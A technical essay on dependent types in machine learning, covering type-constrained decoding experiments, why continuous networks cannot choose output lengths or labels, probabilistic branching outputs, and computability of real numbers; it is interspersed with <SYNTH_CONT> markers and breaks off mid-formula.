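The check involves type inhabitation, the problem of determining whether a given type has any members. This is mostly easy in the TypeScript example, since any string in quotation marks is a member of `string` and any numeral is a member of `number`.

With full dependent types, no procedure can solve the problem in general. *Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean* (2025) gives the reason in brief: types can encode arbitrary theorems. An equation is enough to show it. In Idris, the type

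```idris
(x : Nat ** (y : Nat ** x * x * x = y * y + 2))
```

contains pairs of natural numbers, each with a proof that they solve the equation. The numbers 3 and 5 give a member, since 27 = 25 + 2. Now suppose a model has declared a value of this type and written its name and an equals sign. The program can still become well typed exactly if the equation has a solution. Other equations, with more unknowns, give types of the same kind. To be right about all of them, a prefix check would have to determine which equations have solutions, the same impossible task that rules out a general check for reshapes.

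Checking a finished program is much easier than checking a partial one, because the model has already written down the numbers and the proof, and the kernel only has to confirm them. Many dependent types are also easy to check during generation, such as Vect 3 String, for which counting is enough. But a prefix check for the whole language must sometimes be wrong. It is incomplete if it rejects text that the model could have completed, and unsound if it accepts text that cannot be completed.

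### Fewer compilation errors

Mündler and colleagues tested their incomplete check on six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. The models wrote TypeScript functions for two standard sets of small programming problems, HumanEval (159 problems, four attempts each) and MBPP (384 problems, one attempt each). They also translated functions from Python and repaired programs that did not compile.

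When the models wrote functions from a description, the check reduced compilation errors by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. A perfect syntax check would have removed only 9.0% and 4.8%. The share of programs that passed the tests rose by an average of 3.5% in relative terms. For Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest of the six models on HumanEval, that share rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. The relative gains in programs passing the tests were 5.0% for translation and 37.0% for repair. Typical generation times rose by about 40 to 50%.

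The remaining compilation errors came largely from programs that never ended. In one, CodeLlama 34B started to call `.sort` on a number, which has no such member. The check blocked it, so the model wrote `.toString` instead and then kept adding operations until it ran out of time, even though there was a way to finish the program at every step.

The check covers only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues first let each model write programs without the constraint and kept every one that compiled. They used the constraint only to replace the programs that failed to compile. Since a program that doesn't compile passes no tests, the replacement could raise the score but never lower it.

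### When the check rejects valid programs

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) used the same check on the same six models, but applied it to every program from the first token. They ran each model ten times at three temperatures, which set how random the sampling is. They tested all six models on HumanEval, and the weakest and strongest also on MBPP.

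Unconstrained generation passed more tests in every setting, and the difference was statistically significant in 22 of the 24. For Qwen-2.5-32B on HumanEval at temperature 0.1, 82.3% of the unconstrained programs were correct, against 72.3% of the constrained ones. Fewer constrained programs compiled, 90.9% against 98.1%. The method is meant to guarantee compilation, but 3.5% of the constrained programs hit the time or token limit, and the checking tool crashed on some. Programs from weaker models sometimes compiled more often under the constraint. For CodeLlama-34B at temperature 1.0, the share that compiled rose from 85.5% to 92.0%, with no significant change in correctness.

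Constraining the output of Gemma-2-2B led it to write a program that has the right types but gives wrong answers. The task was to count even and odd palindromes, and without constraints the model called a function `isPalindrome` that it defined further down. TypeScript allows this, but the checking tool doesn't support calls to functions defined later in the file. Under the constraint, the model could write `is` but not the `P` that should follow. It used the nearest available name, `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is "not a number", and later wrote a helper function `isN` that is never called. In other runs, the same workaround left the model stuck in a loop until it reached the limit.

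The checking tool often rejects programs that the compiler accepts. Biagiola and colleagues ran it on 4,231 programs that Gemma-2-2B had written without constraints and that the TypeScript compiler accepted, and it rejected 982 of them, or 23%. They also measured each program's probability under the model that wrote it. At temperature 0.1, the constrained programs were significantly less probable than the unconstrained ones on 22% of the tasks and more probable on only 2%. The constraints forced the model to continue from text that it would hardly ever have written itself, and it did so badly.

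TypeScript is too complicated for a clean experiment on this, so the experiment used TOML, a simple format for configuration files. Its simplicity made it possible to write a grammar that accepts every valid document and then remove features one at a time. The models had to produce 100 documents, and a document counted as correct if it matched the reference exactly.

| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | No space allowed before `=` |
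|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar raised correctness by 54% in relative terms for the smallest model and by 2.5% for Qwen-2.5-32B. The largest model had little to gain because it made almost no syntax errors. In the last column, the grammar forbids the space before an equals sign. A document means the same without that space, so the restricted grammar can still express everything. Yet the largest model lost 97% of its correct answers, and nearly all its outputs hit the time or token limit. Forbidding comments harmed none of the models. The harm from an incomplete check therefore depends on how often the model would have used the excluded part of the language, and has little to do with how large that part is.

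### Why a complete check cannot lower the chance of a valid output

Masking distorts a model's probabilities even when the check is perfect. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits, where the acceptable strings are 00000 and all 16 strings that begin with 1. The model draws each digit with probability 1/2, so every string has probability 1/32. Discarding the unacceptable strings leaves 17 equally likely ones, each with probability 1/17. With masking, the first digit is 0 half the time, since both digits pass the check. After a 0, only further zeros pass, so 00000 has probability 1/2. The distortion arises because the check tests only whether a digit *can* lead to an acceptable string, not how likely it is to do so.

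This looks like an argument against masking, but Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ChopChop*, prove that a complete check never makes a valid output less likely than it was without constraints. Consider a valid text x of n tokens, counting the end marker. If pᵢ is the model's probability for its i-th token given the earlier ones, then unconstrained generation produces x with probability

P(x) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ.

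At step i, let aᵢ be the total probability of all the tokens that pass the check. Masking divides the probability of each such token by aᵢ, so it produces x with probability

Q(x) = (p₁/a₁) · (p₂/a₂) · … · (pₙ/aₙ).

No aᵢ is greater than 1, so Q(x) is at least P(x). The formula for Q applies only if every token of x passes, which a complete check ensures because each beginning of x can be completed to x. In the example, 10000 keeps its probability of 1/32, and all the probability of the 15 unacceptable strings goes to 00000. Nagy and colleagues prove the result for the two usual ways of drawing tokens from the most likely ones. The result can fail for beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once and drops the weaker ones.

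Correct programs are valid, so under a complete check the share of correct programs can't fall either. The TOML results with the complete grammar are consistent with this. The check in the TypeScript experiments is incomplete. It rejects the beginning of the correct program with `isPalindrome`, so that program's probability drops to 0 and is redistributed among other programs. The proof also doesn't account for time, and a slow check can push a good program past a time limit.

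Nagy and colleagues ran into the same problem. Their tool, ChopChop, works out the set of all programs that begin with the text so far, removes those that break a rule, and tests whether any are left. Its type check is complete for the part of TypeScript that its grammar covers, but the grammar leaves out much of the language. They gave three models 72 problems at five temperatures, 360 attempts per model. Without any constraint, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7b produced 214 programs that compiled. It produced 126 with the grammar alone and 274 with both the grammar and the type check.

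The binary example also shows when retrying is better than masking. If the right answer is 10000, a single unconstrained attempt finds it with probability 1/32, and so does masking. Retrying until the string is acceptable finds it with probability 1/17, after about two attempts on average. If only one text in a million were acceptable, retrying would be impractical. Özgü and colleagues try to combine the advantages of both methods by training a small model to estimate how likely each token is to lead to an acceptable text, and adjusting the probabilities accordingly. In their tests, this brought the outputs four to five times closer to the ideal distribution than masking did, by a standard measure of distance, and took at most 25% longer.

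Another remedy is to change the language model. Biagiola and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-32B to write programs that the checking tool accepts, which raised its constrained score on HumanEval from 72.3% to 77.6%. Unconstrained generation still scored higher, at 82.0%. *GrammarRL* (2026) applies the mask during training too, so the model learns from whole outputs produced under the constraint.

### Which mistakes to allow

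If a prefix check for a rich language cannot be both sound and complete, its designers have to choose. Biagiola and colleagues prefer soundness because it preserves the guarantee on the output. But Nagy and colleagues point out that a program can keep that guarantee by checking the finished text before returning it, which an ordinary compiler can do. With this final check in place, an unsound prefix check wastes time on dead ends, while an incomplete one rules out correct answers. Completeness therefore seems preferable for code when a compiler is available.

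Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues chose completeness for Rust, a language with strict rules about which parts of a program may use the same memory at the same time. Their tool fills the gaps in an unfinished program with placeholders and passes it to the normal Rust compiler. If the compiler finds an error, the model receives the message and can go back and revise what it wrote. For a small Rust-like language, they proved in Lean that the method never rejects a program that can still be completed.

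Going back matters because the mistake may be several lines above the token that reveals it. In the paper's example, a model stores a reference to part of a message in a variable called `tag`, alters the message, and then starts to use `tag` again, which Rust forbids. A mask can only block the full stop after `tag`, so the model has to extend those three letters into another name that the program has yet to define, which hardly any programmer would do. The sensible fix is to copy the text into `tag` in the first place, but masking doesn't let the model edit that line. In most cases across seven models and two kinds of Rust task, feedback during generation led to fewer compilation errors and more correct programs than feedback at the end.

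A constraint can occasionally guarantee an output's content as well as its form. Nagy and colleagues asked models to rewrite short programs without changing what they compute, and allowed only outputs that a fixed set of algebraic rules could prove equivalent to the original. The models succeeded in 124 of 150 attempts, compared with 26 without constraints. A grammar alone was not enough. One model began with an English sentence introducing its answer, and the sentence parsed as a series of function calls. The equivalence check excludes such outputs, but it needs an original program to compare them with.

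## Why a continuous function cannot choose a length or a label

Unlike a language model, which draws tokens at random until it reaches an end marker, many networks return plain numbers in one pass. Suppose such a network receives a photograph of a street and has to return the position of each car, in metres along the road. Two cars call for a list of two numbers, and three cars for a list of three. The output type is a dependent pair,

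```idris
(n : Nat ** Vect n Real)
```

where Real stands for the real numbers. Writing this type down is easy, but no continuous function from photographs to this type ever returns lists of two different lengths.

### The argument

The members of the type with n = 2 are the pairs of real numbers, which form the plane R². Those with n = 3 form the space R³, and so on. The whole type is the disjoint union

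R⁰ ⊔ R¹ ⊔ R² ⊔ R³ ⊔ …

in which R⁰ contains only the empty list, and no list belongs to two pieces. Continuity also needs a distance between outputs. Two lists of the same length are close if their entries are close. Lists of different lengths are at least 1 apart, whatever their entries, so everything within a distance of less than 1 from a list of length 2 also has length 2.

A photograph with p pixels is a list of p brightness values between 0 and 1, so the photographs form a box, [0, 1]ᵖ. A subset of the box is open if, for each point in the subset, it also contains every point of the box within some positive distance. Any photograph can fade into any other along a straight line inside the box, so the box is connected, meaning that it cannot be split into two non-empty open subsets that don't overlap.

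Let f be a continuous function from the box to the disjoint union. Let A be the set of photographs for which f returns a list of length 2, and let B be the set of all other photographs.

1. Take any x in A. By continuity, there is a distance within which every photograph has an output less than 1 away from f(x). All those outputs have length 2, so A is open.
2. Take any x in B. By the same reasoning, all photographs close enough to x have outputs of the same length as f(x), which is not 2. So B is open.
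3. A and B do not overlap, and together they fill the box. The box is connected, so one of them is empty.

So if f returns a list of length 2 for one photograph, it returns a list of length 2 for every photograph. The same proof works for any other length.

Suppose a photograph with two cars gradually fades into one with three. The output has length 2 for the first picture and length 3 for the last, so the length has to change somewhere in between, perhaps when the third car is half transparent. No list has length 2.5, so the length must jump. Functions that change the length are easy to program. For example, a filter that keeps the positive entries of a list turns [0.001, 5] into a list of two numbers and [−0.001, 5] into a list of one. This filter is a valid function of type Vect 2 Real -> (n : Nat ** Vect n Real), but it is not continuous.

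The proof works for any definition of distance that makes reading the length a continuous operation, because the outputs of each length then form an open set. A definition that puts [4, 7] close to [4, 7, 0.001] doesn't meet this condition. It would let an output change continuously from the longer list to the shorter one as the last entry went to 0, but a program that reads n from the pair would get 3 until the entry reached 0, and then 2. The discontinuity would be in the operation that reads the length instead of in the network.

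The length can still depend on a discrete part of the input. The function replicate from the Idris examples can return a list of any length because it receives the length as an argument. Similarly, a transformer can return one vector for each input token, so a longer text gives a longer output. In the photograph example, however, the number of cars has to be computed from the brightness values, which are continuous.

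### Labels

Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, prove the corresponding result for classifiers. Their classifier N takes an input from a box [−M, M]ⁿ and returns a label from a finite set, in which any two different labels are a distance of 1 apart. N is continuous only if it gives every input the same label. The proof is the one above with labels in place of lengths. (In one standard model of computing with exact real numbers, such a classifier is not even computable unless it is constant.)

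A useful classifier is therefore discontinuous, and Zhou and colleagues look for the best continuous substitute. They apply the classifier to sets of inputs, since a measurement of 0.3 with an error of up to 0.01 stands for the interval from 0.29 to 0.31. The exact answer for a set is the set of all labels that N gives to its members. An approximation may add labels to this answer but may not leave any out. The approximation is robust if each set of inputs can be slightly enlarged without adding labels to the approximation's answer.

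Their example has two labels on the interval [−1, 1]:

N(x) = c₁ if x ≤ 0, and N(x) = c₂ if x > 0.

At x = 0.3 the answer is c₂, and it is still c₂ for the whole interval from 0.2 to 0.4. At x = 0.001 a narrower interval is necessary, such as 0.0005 to 0.0015, but one exists. At x = 0 there is none. N(0) is c₁, but every interval around 0 contains positive numbers, however narrow it is, so c₂ always comes in. A robust approximation has to return both labels there. The tightest one, with as few extra labels as possible, returns

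- {c₁} if x < 0,
- {c₁, c₂} if x = 0,
- {c₂} if x > 0.

Zhou and colleagues prove that any robust approximation of a non-constant classifier N, meaning one that uses more than one label, returns multiple labels for at least one individual input. If it returned only one label for each input x, that label would have to be N(x), because the approximation must include N(x). Robustness would then make N continuous and therefore constant.

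Losing one point out of an interval matters little. The tightest approximation has to return several labels only on the boundaries between classes, which in typical applications have no volume, just as a line in a plane has no area. But when Zhou and colleagues wrote, it was an open problem whether a computer can always calculate this approximation. Practical methods use looser ones, which may return several labels over a region with volume.

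### Training doesn't help

Training cannot change the length of a continuous network's output. The weights are real numbers, and the output depends continuously on them as well as on the input. The two-layer network from the TorchLean example has two inputs and 33 parameters, so an input and a set of weights together form a point in R³⁵, which is a connected space. The proof for photographs also applies to these points, so a continuous network has one output length for all inputs and all weights. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves the weights in finite steps, but it cannot reach another length because no set of weights produces one.

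The programmer can put a jump in by hand. Bruno Gavranović, the author of TensorType, discusses this in an essay called "Types and Neural Networks" (April 2026), which the Japanese site TechFeed summarises. The example uses the type Either A B, whose members are a member of A marked Left or a member of B marked Right. In outline, the program is

```haskell
output input weights =
  if goesLeft input weights
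    then Left (leftValue input weights)
    else Right (rightValue input weights)
```

This function can return both kinds of output, but according to the summary, gradient updates cannot correct a wrong choice of branch.

Suppose a program with a single weight w returns a list of two numbers if w < 0 and a list of three otherwise. The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is 1 for a wrong length and 0 for the right one. If the right length is 3 and w is −0.2, the loss is 1. Small changes to w don't affect the loss, so its derivative is 0 and gradient descent never changes w. In a larger network, the branches may share weights with the condition `goesLeft`, and an update meant for something else could push the condition over its threshold, but only by luck, because the gradient contains no information about which way the threshold lies.

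Software that computes derivatives automatically has the same limitation. Piastra's *Differentiating Algorithms*, a set of university lecture slides, explains that such software handles a loop by working on the trace of one particular execution. If a function computes xⁿ by multiplying by x in a loop, running it with n = 3 produces a trace with three multiplications by x, whose derivative with respect to x is 3x². The trace doesn't include a fourth multiplication, so it can't show whether a fourth would have improved the result.

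### Sorting

A function can involve choices and still be continuous. Sorting a list is one example, even though it seems to consist entirely of choices. It turns (2.01, 2) into (2, 2.01) and leaves (1.99, 2) unchanged, so these two close inputs have close outputs.

If no entry of a list changes by more than ε, no entry of the sorted list does either. Let s be the k-th smallest entry. At least k entries are no larger than s, and after the change those entries are no larger than s + ε, so the new k-th smallest entry is at most s + ε. The same argument with the two lists swapped shows that it is at least s − ε.

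The permutation that sorts the list, however, is not a continuous function of the list. For (2.01, 2) it swaps the two positions, and for (1.99, 2) it leaves them in place. There are only finitely many permutations of n positions, so they behave like labels, and a continuous function from a box to permutations is constant. The sorting permutation changes where two entries are equal. At that point both permutations give the same sorted list, so the sorted list stays continuous even though the permutation jumps.

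A verified sorting function may return the sorted list together with evidence that the list is a rearrangement of the input. If that evidence records which entry went where, the richer output type has a discontinuous component that the sorted list alone does not have.

### Rotations

Topology can create obstacles other than connectedness. The rotations of an object form a connected space, since any rotation can turn gradually into any other, but a network that estimates an object's orientation still faces an obstacle because it has to express the rotation in numbers.

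A single number that varies continuously cannot distinguish all rotations in the plane. Suppose the code is the angle, from 0° up to 360°. The rotations by 359° and 1° are almost the same, but their codes are 358 apart. A continuous network that learns these codes has to get from 359 to 1 somewhere, and on the way it returns 180, which points the object backwards. For any continuous code g(θ) that uses one number, the difference g(θ) − g(θ + 180°) has the opposite sign half a turn later, so it is 0 at some angle, and two opposite rotations have the same code. The cosine and sine of the angle are enough together, because they vary continuously and no two rotations share the same pair.

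In three dimensions, engineers often use quaternions, which encode a rotation as four numbers. Each rotation has two codes, q and −q. A rotation by an angle θ about a vertical axis has the code (cos(θ/2), 0, 0, sin(θ/2)). This is (1, 0, 0, 0) at 0° and (−1, 0, 0, 0) after a full turn, even though the object is back where it started. An encoder that gives each rotation only one of its two codes must therefore jump somewhere during the turn. No continuous encoding with four or fewer numbers gives every three-dimensional rotation a different code. Five numbers are enough, and six make the encoding simple, because it can consist of the first two columns of the rotation matrix, from which the third can be calculated.

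A program must then turn the network's numbers back into a rotation. In the plane, it divides the pair (u, v) by its length to get a cosine and a sine, which fails at (0, 0). *Universal Approximation Theorems for Differentiable Geometric Deep Learning* (Kratsios and Papon, 2021) gives the background to this failure. Any continuous function f into Rᵐ can shrink gradually to a constant if we multiply it by 1 − t as t goes from 0 to 1. The identity function on a circle cannot shrink gradually to a constant while its values stay on the circle. So if a network encodes plane rotations in Rᵐ and a decoder that is continuous on all of Rᵐ turns them back into rotations, the result differs from the original by 180° for at least one rotation. Dividing by the length avoids this only because it is undefined at (0, 0).

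Kratsios and Papon prove a much more general result of this kind for manifolds, which are spaces such as circles and spheres that look like flat space close up. Between any two compact manifolds, apart from trivial cases, there is a continuous function that a model built around one reference point cannot approximate everywhere. To avoid this problem, they study approximation only on regions of limited size.

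### Text as input

Prompts are lists of tokens from a finite vocabulary. No prompt is arbitrarily close to another, so the prompts do not form a connected space. Every function on them is continuous, so the argument used for photographs does not apply to prompts.

A language model first converts tokens into vectors of real numbers, and its layers are continuous functions of those vectors. But only isolated points of that space correspond to tokens. Suppose the word "two" has the code 0, the word "three" has the code 1, and a network computes 2 + z from a code z. The network returns 2 for "two" and 3 for "three". It would return 2.5 for the code 0.5, but no word has that code, so a program can safely round the result to a whole number and use it as a length.

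Digital photographs are also discrete, because a pixel often has just 256 levels of brightness, but this helps much less. Suppose a network's output changes by at most 10 times the change in brightness, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Brightness must then change by at least 0.1, or about 25 levels, for the output to go from 2 to 3. The photographs in between all exist, and some of them give outputs near 2.5, so the continuous argument is still a good idealisation.

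The argument about training also holds for text, because with the prompt fixed, the output is still a continuous function of the weights until a step rounds it or samples from it.

### Accepting the jump

Most classifiers are discontinuous at the last step, where argmax turns a continuous network's scores into a label. The car detector could work the same way, with one score for each permitted number of cars. A tiny change in the input can flip the label only where the top two scores are nearly equal. If the top score leads every other by 0.6, and no lead can shrink by more than 3 per unit of change in the input, the label cannot change for any input less than 0.2 away.

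The other drawback is that argmax has derivative 0 wherever it has one, so gradient descent can't use it during training. Programs therefore train on the continuous scores and apply argmax only when somebody uses the network. *∂B Nets* (Wright, 2023) applies the idea to the weights as well. Training adjusts a "soft" network with real weights. After training, a separate step "hardens" each weight to true or false. Wright describes the resulting discrete network as equivalent to the soft one, with no loss of accuracy. In preliminary experiments, ∂B nets performed comparably to other methods on standard problems.

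Allowing a classifier to answer "abstain" can separate inputs with different labels. In the two-label example, suppose the classifier abstains whenever x is between −0.1 and 0.1, inclusive. Inputs labeled c₁ are then more than 0.2 away from inputs labeled c₂, so no change of 0.2 or less can turn one label into the other. However, the classifier now abstains on a tenth of the interval.

If "abstain" is simply a third label, the classifier is still not continuous, because the set of labels is finite and the classifier now jumps at −0.1 and at 0.1. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by using sets of labels and treating {c₁, c₂} as a vaguer version of {c₁}, not as a separate point at distance 1 from it. Every input close enough to one with the answer {c₁, c₂} then gets an answer compatible with "c₁ or c₂". How useful this is depends on what is done with the answer. If a person reviews the doubtful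 cases, nothing contradicts the vague answer. But if a car brakes whenever its classifier abstains, a tiny change in the input can again determine whether it brakes or drives on.

### Padding with a mask

Another common solution fixes a maximum length and marks the entries that count. Suppose the car detector allows for up to four cars and returns

positions (12, 30, 47, 0) and mask (1, 1, 0.4, 0).

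The output is always eight numbers, so a continuous network can produce it. To turn those numbers into a list of cars, a program has to decide which entries count. With a threshold of 0.5 there are two cars, and if the entry at 0.4 rose to 0.51 there would be three. This jump happens in the thresholding step, so the network itself is still continuous.

Some calculations can use the mask values as weights instead of applying the threshold. The sum of the mask, 2.4, is a reasonable estimate of the number of cars, and it varies continuously. But a list cannot have 2.4 elements, so the sum cannot be the length n for a function that takes a Vect n Real as input.

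Padding also limits how many items the network can return and wastes part of its output. If the maximum is four cars, the network cannot return a fifth. If the maximum were 1,000 and most streets had three cars, the network would usually compute nearly 1,000 positions for the program to discard. *Learning to Unscramble Feynman Loop Integrals with SAILIR* (2026) describes an extreme case from particle physics. Its network chooses the next step in simplifying a formula, and the number of valid steps varies by formula. An ordinary output layer has a fixed number of neurons, so it would need a neuron for every step that could ever be valid, and a mask would discard nearly all the scores. SAILIR instead uses a network that takes the formula and one candidate step and returns a score. The program runs this network once for each valid step. As with replicate, this avoids the problem because the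 number of candidates comes from outside the continuous part.

### A probability for each branch

The remaining way out changes what the network returns. Gavranović, posting as bgavran (2026), wrote that the essay began with a narrow question about dependent pairs: how could training produce a network whose every output is guaranteed to be one? As TechFeed summarises the answer for Either A B, the fixed condition gives way to three differentiable functions of the input and the weights:

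- f_c, which returns a probability distribution over the two branches,
- f_A, which returns a member of A,
- f_B, which returns a member of B.

The program draws a branch from the distribution and returns the matching value. A distribution over two branches is a single number between 0 and 1, and those numbers form a connected space. The network's output can therefore move smoothly from "certainly Left" to "certainly Right", and the returned value has the right type whichever branch the program draws.

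This repairs the example with the single weight. The probability of length 3 is now the sigmoid of w, whereas before the network chose length 3 exactly when w ≥ 0. At w = −0.2 this probability is 0.45. A standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Here the right answer is length 3, so the loss is about 0.80. Its derivative with respect to w is 0.45 − 1 = −0.55, which is no longer 0. One step of gradient descent with step size 1 moves w to 0.35 and raises the probability of length 3 to 0.59.

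A dependent pair works the same way, with a probability for each n and a function into Rⁿ for each n. Suppose a photograph shows three cars, at 12, 30 and 47 metres. The network gives length 3 a probability of 0.3, and its function for length 3 returns (11, 30, 49). A suitable loss adds the two errors:

−log 0.3 + (11 − 12)² + (30 − 30)² + (49 − 47)² ≈ 1.2 + 5 = 6.2.

Gradient descent can reduce both parts by making length 3 more likely and by moving 11 towards 12 and 49 towards 47. This photograph does not train the functions for the other lengths, which require photographs with other numbers of cars.

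Several other systems from 2026 have the same structure. *Constructing a Neuro-Symbolic Mathematician from First Principles* (2026) uses it for steps in a mathematical argument, where operations take different numbers of arguments. The probability of a step is the probability of the operation times the probability of each argument, given the operation and the arguments so far:

P(op) · P(τ₁ | op) · P(τ₂ | op, τ₁) · …

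*JevSpawn* (2026) has an example in which a player may move one step north or up to two steps east. The program chooses the direction first, and that determines how many steps are permitted, so "two steps north" is never an option. In these two cases the second component is discrete. *Constrained Goal-directed Planar Graph Generation with Grammar-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to the car detector. Its network picks a rule for extending a graph together with a vector of real numbers, and a separately trained module then moves those numbers towards the range that is feasible for that rule.

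The method works best if the training data include the right branch. *GADAR* (2026), a network for planning problems, selects a kind of action and then as many arguments as that kind requires. It learns from an expert program's plans, so training can compare each choice with the expert's. If the only training signal is a score for the finished result, the program has to sample branches and learn which ones tend to score well. This is reinforcement learning, and its gradient estimates are usually much noisier.

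Drawing at random also causes errors when the network is in use. In the example with two labels on [−1, 1], suppose the probability of c₂ is the sigmoid of 20x. At x = 0.1 this is 0.88, so the program returns the wrong label 12% of the time on an input that argmax would always label correctly. Making the sigmoid steeper reduces these errors but brings back the sensitivity near 0. Always taking the most likely branch removes the randomness but is the same as using argmax.

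When lists have no maximum length, nobody can write a separate function for every length n, so the network has to build the list step by step, giving a probability at each step that another entry follows. A language model does something similar when it draws either another token or the end marker. *TensorType* (Gavranović, 2026) argues that flattening structured data into sequences loses information that should guide learning. Gavranović wants the model to choose instead between the constructors of a type, such as Left and Right, which are the natural choices in a typed program. Constrained decoding restores the types only after training and does not change the probabilities the model has learned.

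There is still little evidence for training with the structure. TechFeed repeats a chess comparison between GPT-4 and AlphaZero. GPT-4, a 2023 language model with a reported 1.8 trillion parameters, plays at an Elo rating of about 1371 and makes illegal moves in 30% of its games. AlphaZero, which has 60 million parameters and the rules of chess built into its training, is rated above 3400 and makes no illegal moves. But AlphaZero also trained only on chess, played millions of games against itself and searches ahead before each move, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the rules. A fairer test would train two networks of the same size on the same programs, one to produce tokens and the other to produce constructors.

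## What a checker can decide about real numbers

The types in the earlier sections depend on whole numbers, which a checker can compare by computing them. A type can also depend on real numbers, such as the bounds a and b in the type of outputs between a and b. To compare two such types, the checker must decide whether their bounds are equal, and no program can do this for all real numbers.

### A number that is zero if a program never halts

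A real number can have infinitely many digits, so a computer cannot store them all, but it can store a program that produces them. In the usual definition, a program represents the real number x if, for every natural number n, it returns a fraction that differs from x by at most 2⁻ⁿ. Such programs exist for √2, for π and for the output of a sigmoid network with rational weights and inputs.

Take any program P and define a number z by the following procedure. Given n, run P for n steps. If P halts at step k during this run, return 2⁻ᵏ. Otherwise, return 0.

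If P never halts, every approximation is 0, so z = 0. If P halts at step k, then z = 2⁻ᵏ. The approximations are exact from n = k onwards, and before that the answer 0 is off by 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than 2⁻ⁿ. The recipe therefore defines a real number whether or not P halts. A program that could tell for every such z whether it equals 0 would solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. For example, if P searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, then z = 0 if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

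If z is not 0, a checker can eventually confirm this from the approximations. For example, if z is 2⁻⁵, the difference from 0 appears at n = 5. But if z is 0, the checker can never confirm it, because every approximation also fits some tiny positive number.

A person may still be able to prove that P never halts, and a checker can then use that proof to accept z = 0, just as it accepted n + m = m + n in the section on tensor shapes. The programmer needs such proofs for lengths only when the sizes are unknown, but may need one to show that two real numbers are equal even when both are completely specified.

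The same difficulty affects networks. A network that computes ReLU(x) + z returns 0 for the input 0 if and only if P never halts. The results below on particular networks therefore assume that the weights are rational, as they are in any network stored on a computer.

### Why computable functions are continuous

A program that computes a function f on exact real numbers has to work with approximations of both the input and the output. It can request an approximation of the input x to within any positive error, as often as necessary, and for every n it must return a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of f(x). Any function that a program can compute in this way for all real x is continuous.

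1. Fix an input x and a number n. Answer each request for an approximation with error 2⁻ᵐ by a fraction that is twice as good, within 2⁻ᵐ/2 of x.
2. The program returns a fraction q after finitely many requests. Let 2⁻ᴹ be the smallest error that it requested.
3. Take any x′ within 2⁻ᴹ/2 of x. All the answers are good enough for x′ too, so the program also returns q for x′.
4. Both f(x) and f(x′) are within 2⁻ⁿ of q, so they differ by at most 2 · 2⁻ⁿ. This works for every n, so f is continuous at x.

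Giving the program the source code for x instead of approximations would not help. Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield, and independently Tseitin, proved around 1960 that functions computed from source code on all computable real numbers are also continuous.

A program can compute ReLU from approximations to its input. If a is within 2⁻ⁿ of x, then ReLU(a) is within 2⁻ⁿ of ReLU(x), so the program doesn't need to determine whether x is positive. But no program can compute the step function that is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others. Given the approximations 0, 0, 0 and so on, it would have to output a number near 1 after reading finitely many of them, even though those would also fit a negative number close enough to 0. The converse of the theorem is false, because a constant function is continuous even if no program can approximate its value to arbitrary precision.

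By the connectedness argument, a continuous function on photographs cannot choose between two lengths or two labels, so neither can a program that computes a function of exact brightness values. The program can round an approximation to a whole number, but the result may depend on which approximation it uses. For the number 2.5, the approximations 2.49 and 2.51 give lengths 2 and 3, so the program no longer computes a function of the exact number. Zhou and colleagues use this model of computation for their robustness analysis. Their software encloses each value in an interval whose endpoints have finitely many digits, and for many networks it can make the final interval as narrow as desired.

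### Real numbers that run and real numbers that do not

Proof assistants offer two kinds of real numbers. Constructive reals are programs like those above, each with a proof that its approximations are consistent with one another. Rocq has libraries of them, and a user can compute 100 digits of such a number. Functions between constructive reals are programs too, so they are continuous.

In constructive mathematics, a proof of "A or B" must contain a way to find out which holds, so nobody can prove that every real number is either equal to 0 or not. Constructive proofs use a weaker statement instead, that for every real number x and every ε > 0, either x < ε or x > 0. To choose between them, a program computes an approximation a of x with an error of at most ε/4. If a < ε/2, then x < ε. Otherwise, x > 0. When x is between 0 and ε, both statements are true, so either answer is correct.

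Many theorems of ordinary analysis have constructive versions with a similar tolerance. Suppose a continuous function is negative at 0 and positive at 1. By the ordinary intermediate value theorem, the function is exactly 0 somewhere in between. The constructive version gives, for every ε > 0, a point where the function's value is less than ε from 0.

Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, uses classical real numbers. It defines a real number as a class of sequences of fractions whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another, and two sequences represent the same number if their difference tends to 0. The definition requires no known speed of convergence, so the first million terms of a sequence may be far from its limit. Mathlib also assumes that every statement is either true or false. One can therefore prove in one line that z = 0 or z ≠ 0 for the number z built from P, without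 establishing which. Users can also define the step function, but they must mark it `noncomputable`, and Lean then produces no executable code for it.

In return, they can use all of ordinary analysis. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, concerns a function of complex numbers, which Mathlib builds from its classical reals. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the November 2026 proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean and depends directly only on Mathlib. TorchLean uses classical reals in proofs but runs its networks with floating-point numbers, which round most results.

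### A formal proof about every continuous function

General facts about neural networks are also within reach. The universal approximation theorem states that networks can come as close as desired to any continuous function. Bryant, Woodcock and Foster (2025), in *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function*, proved a version of it in Isabelle, whose real numbers are classical too. Their version covers functions f of one real input on an interval from a to b. The activation function σ can be the sigmoid or any other bounded function that tends to 0 on the far left and to 1 on the far right. For every ε > 0, there are numbers N and w such that

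G(x) = f(a) σ(w(x − x₀)) + Σₖ (f(xₖ) − f(xₖ₋₁)) σ(w(x − xₖ)), where k runs from 2 to N + 1,

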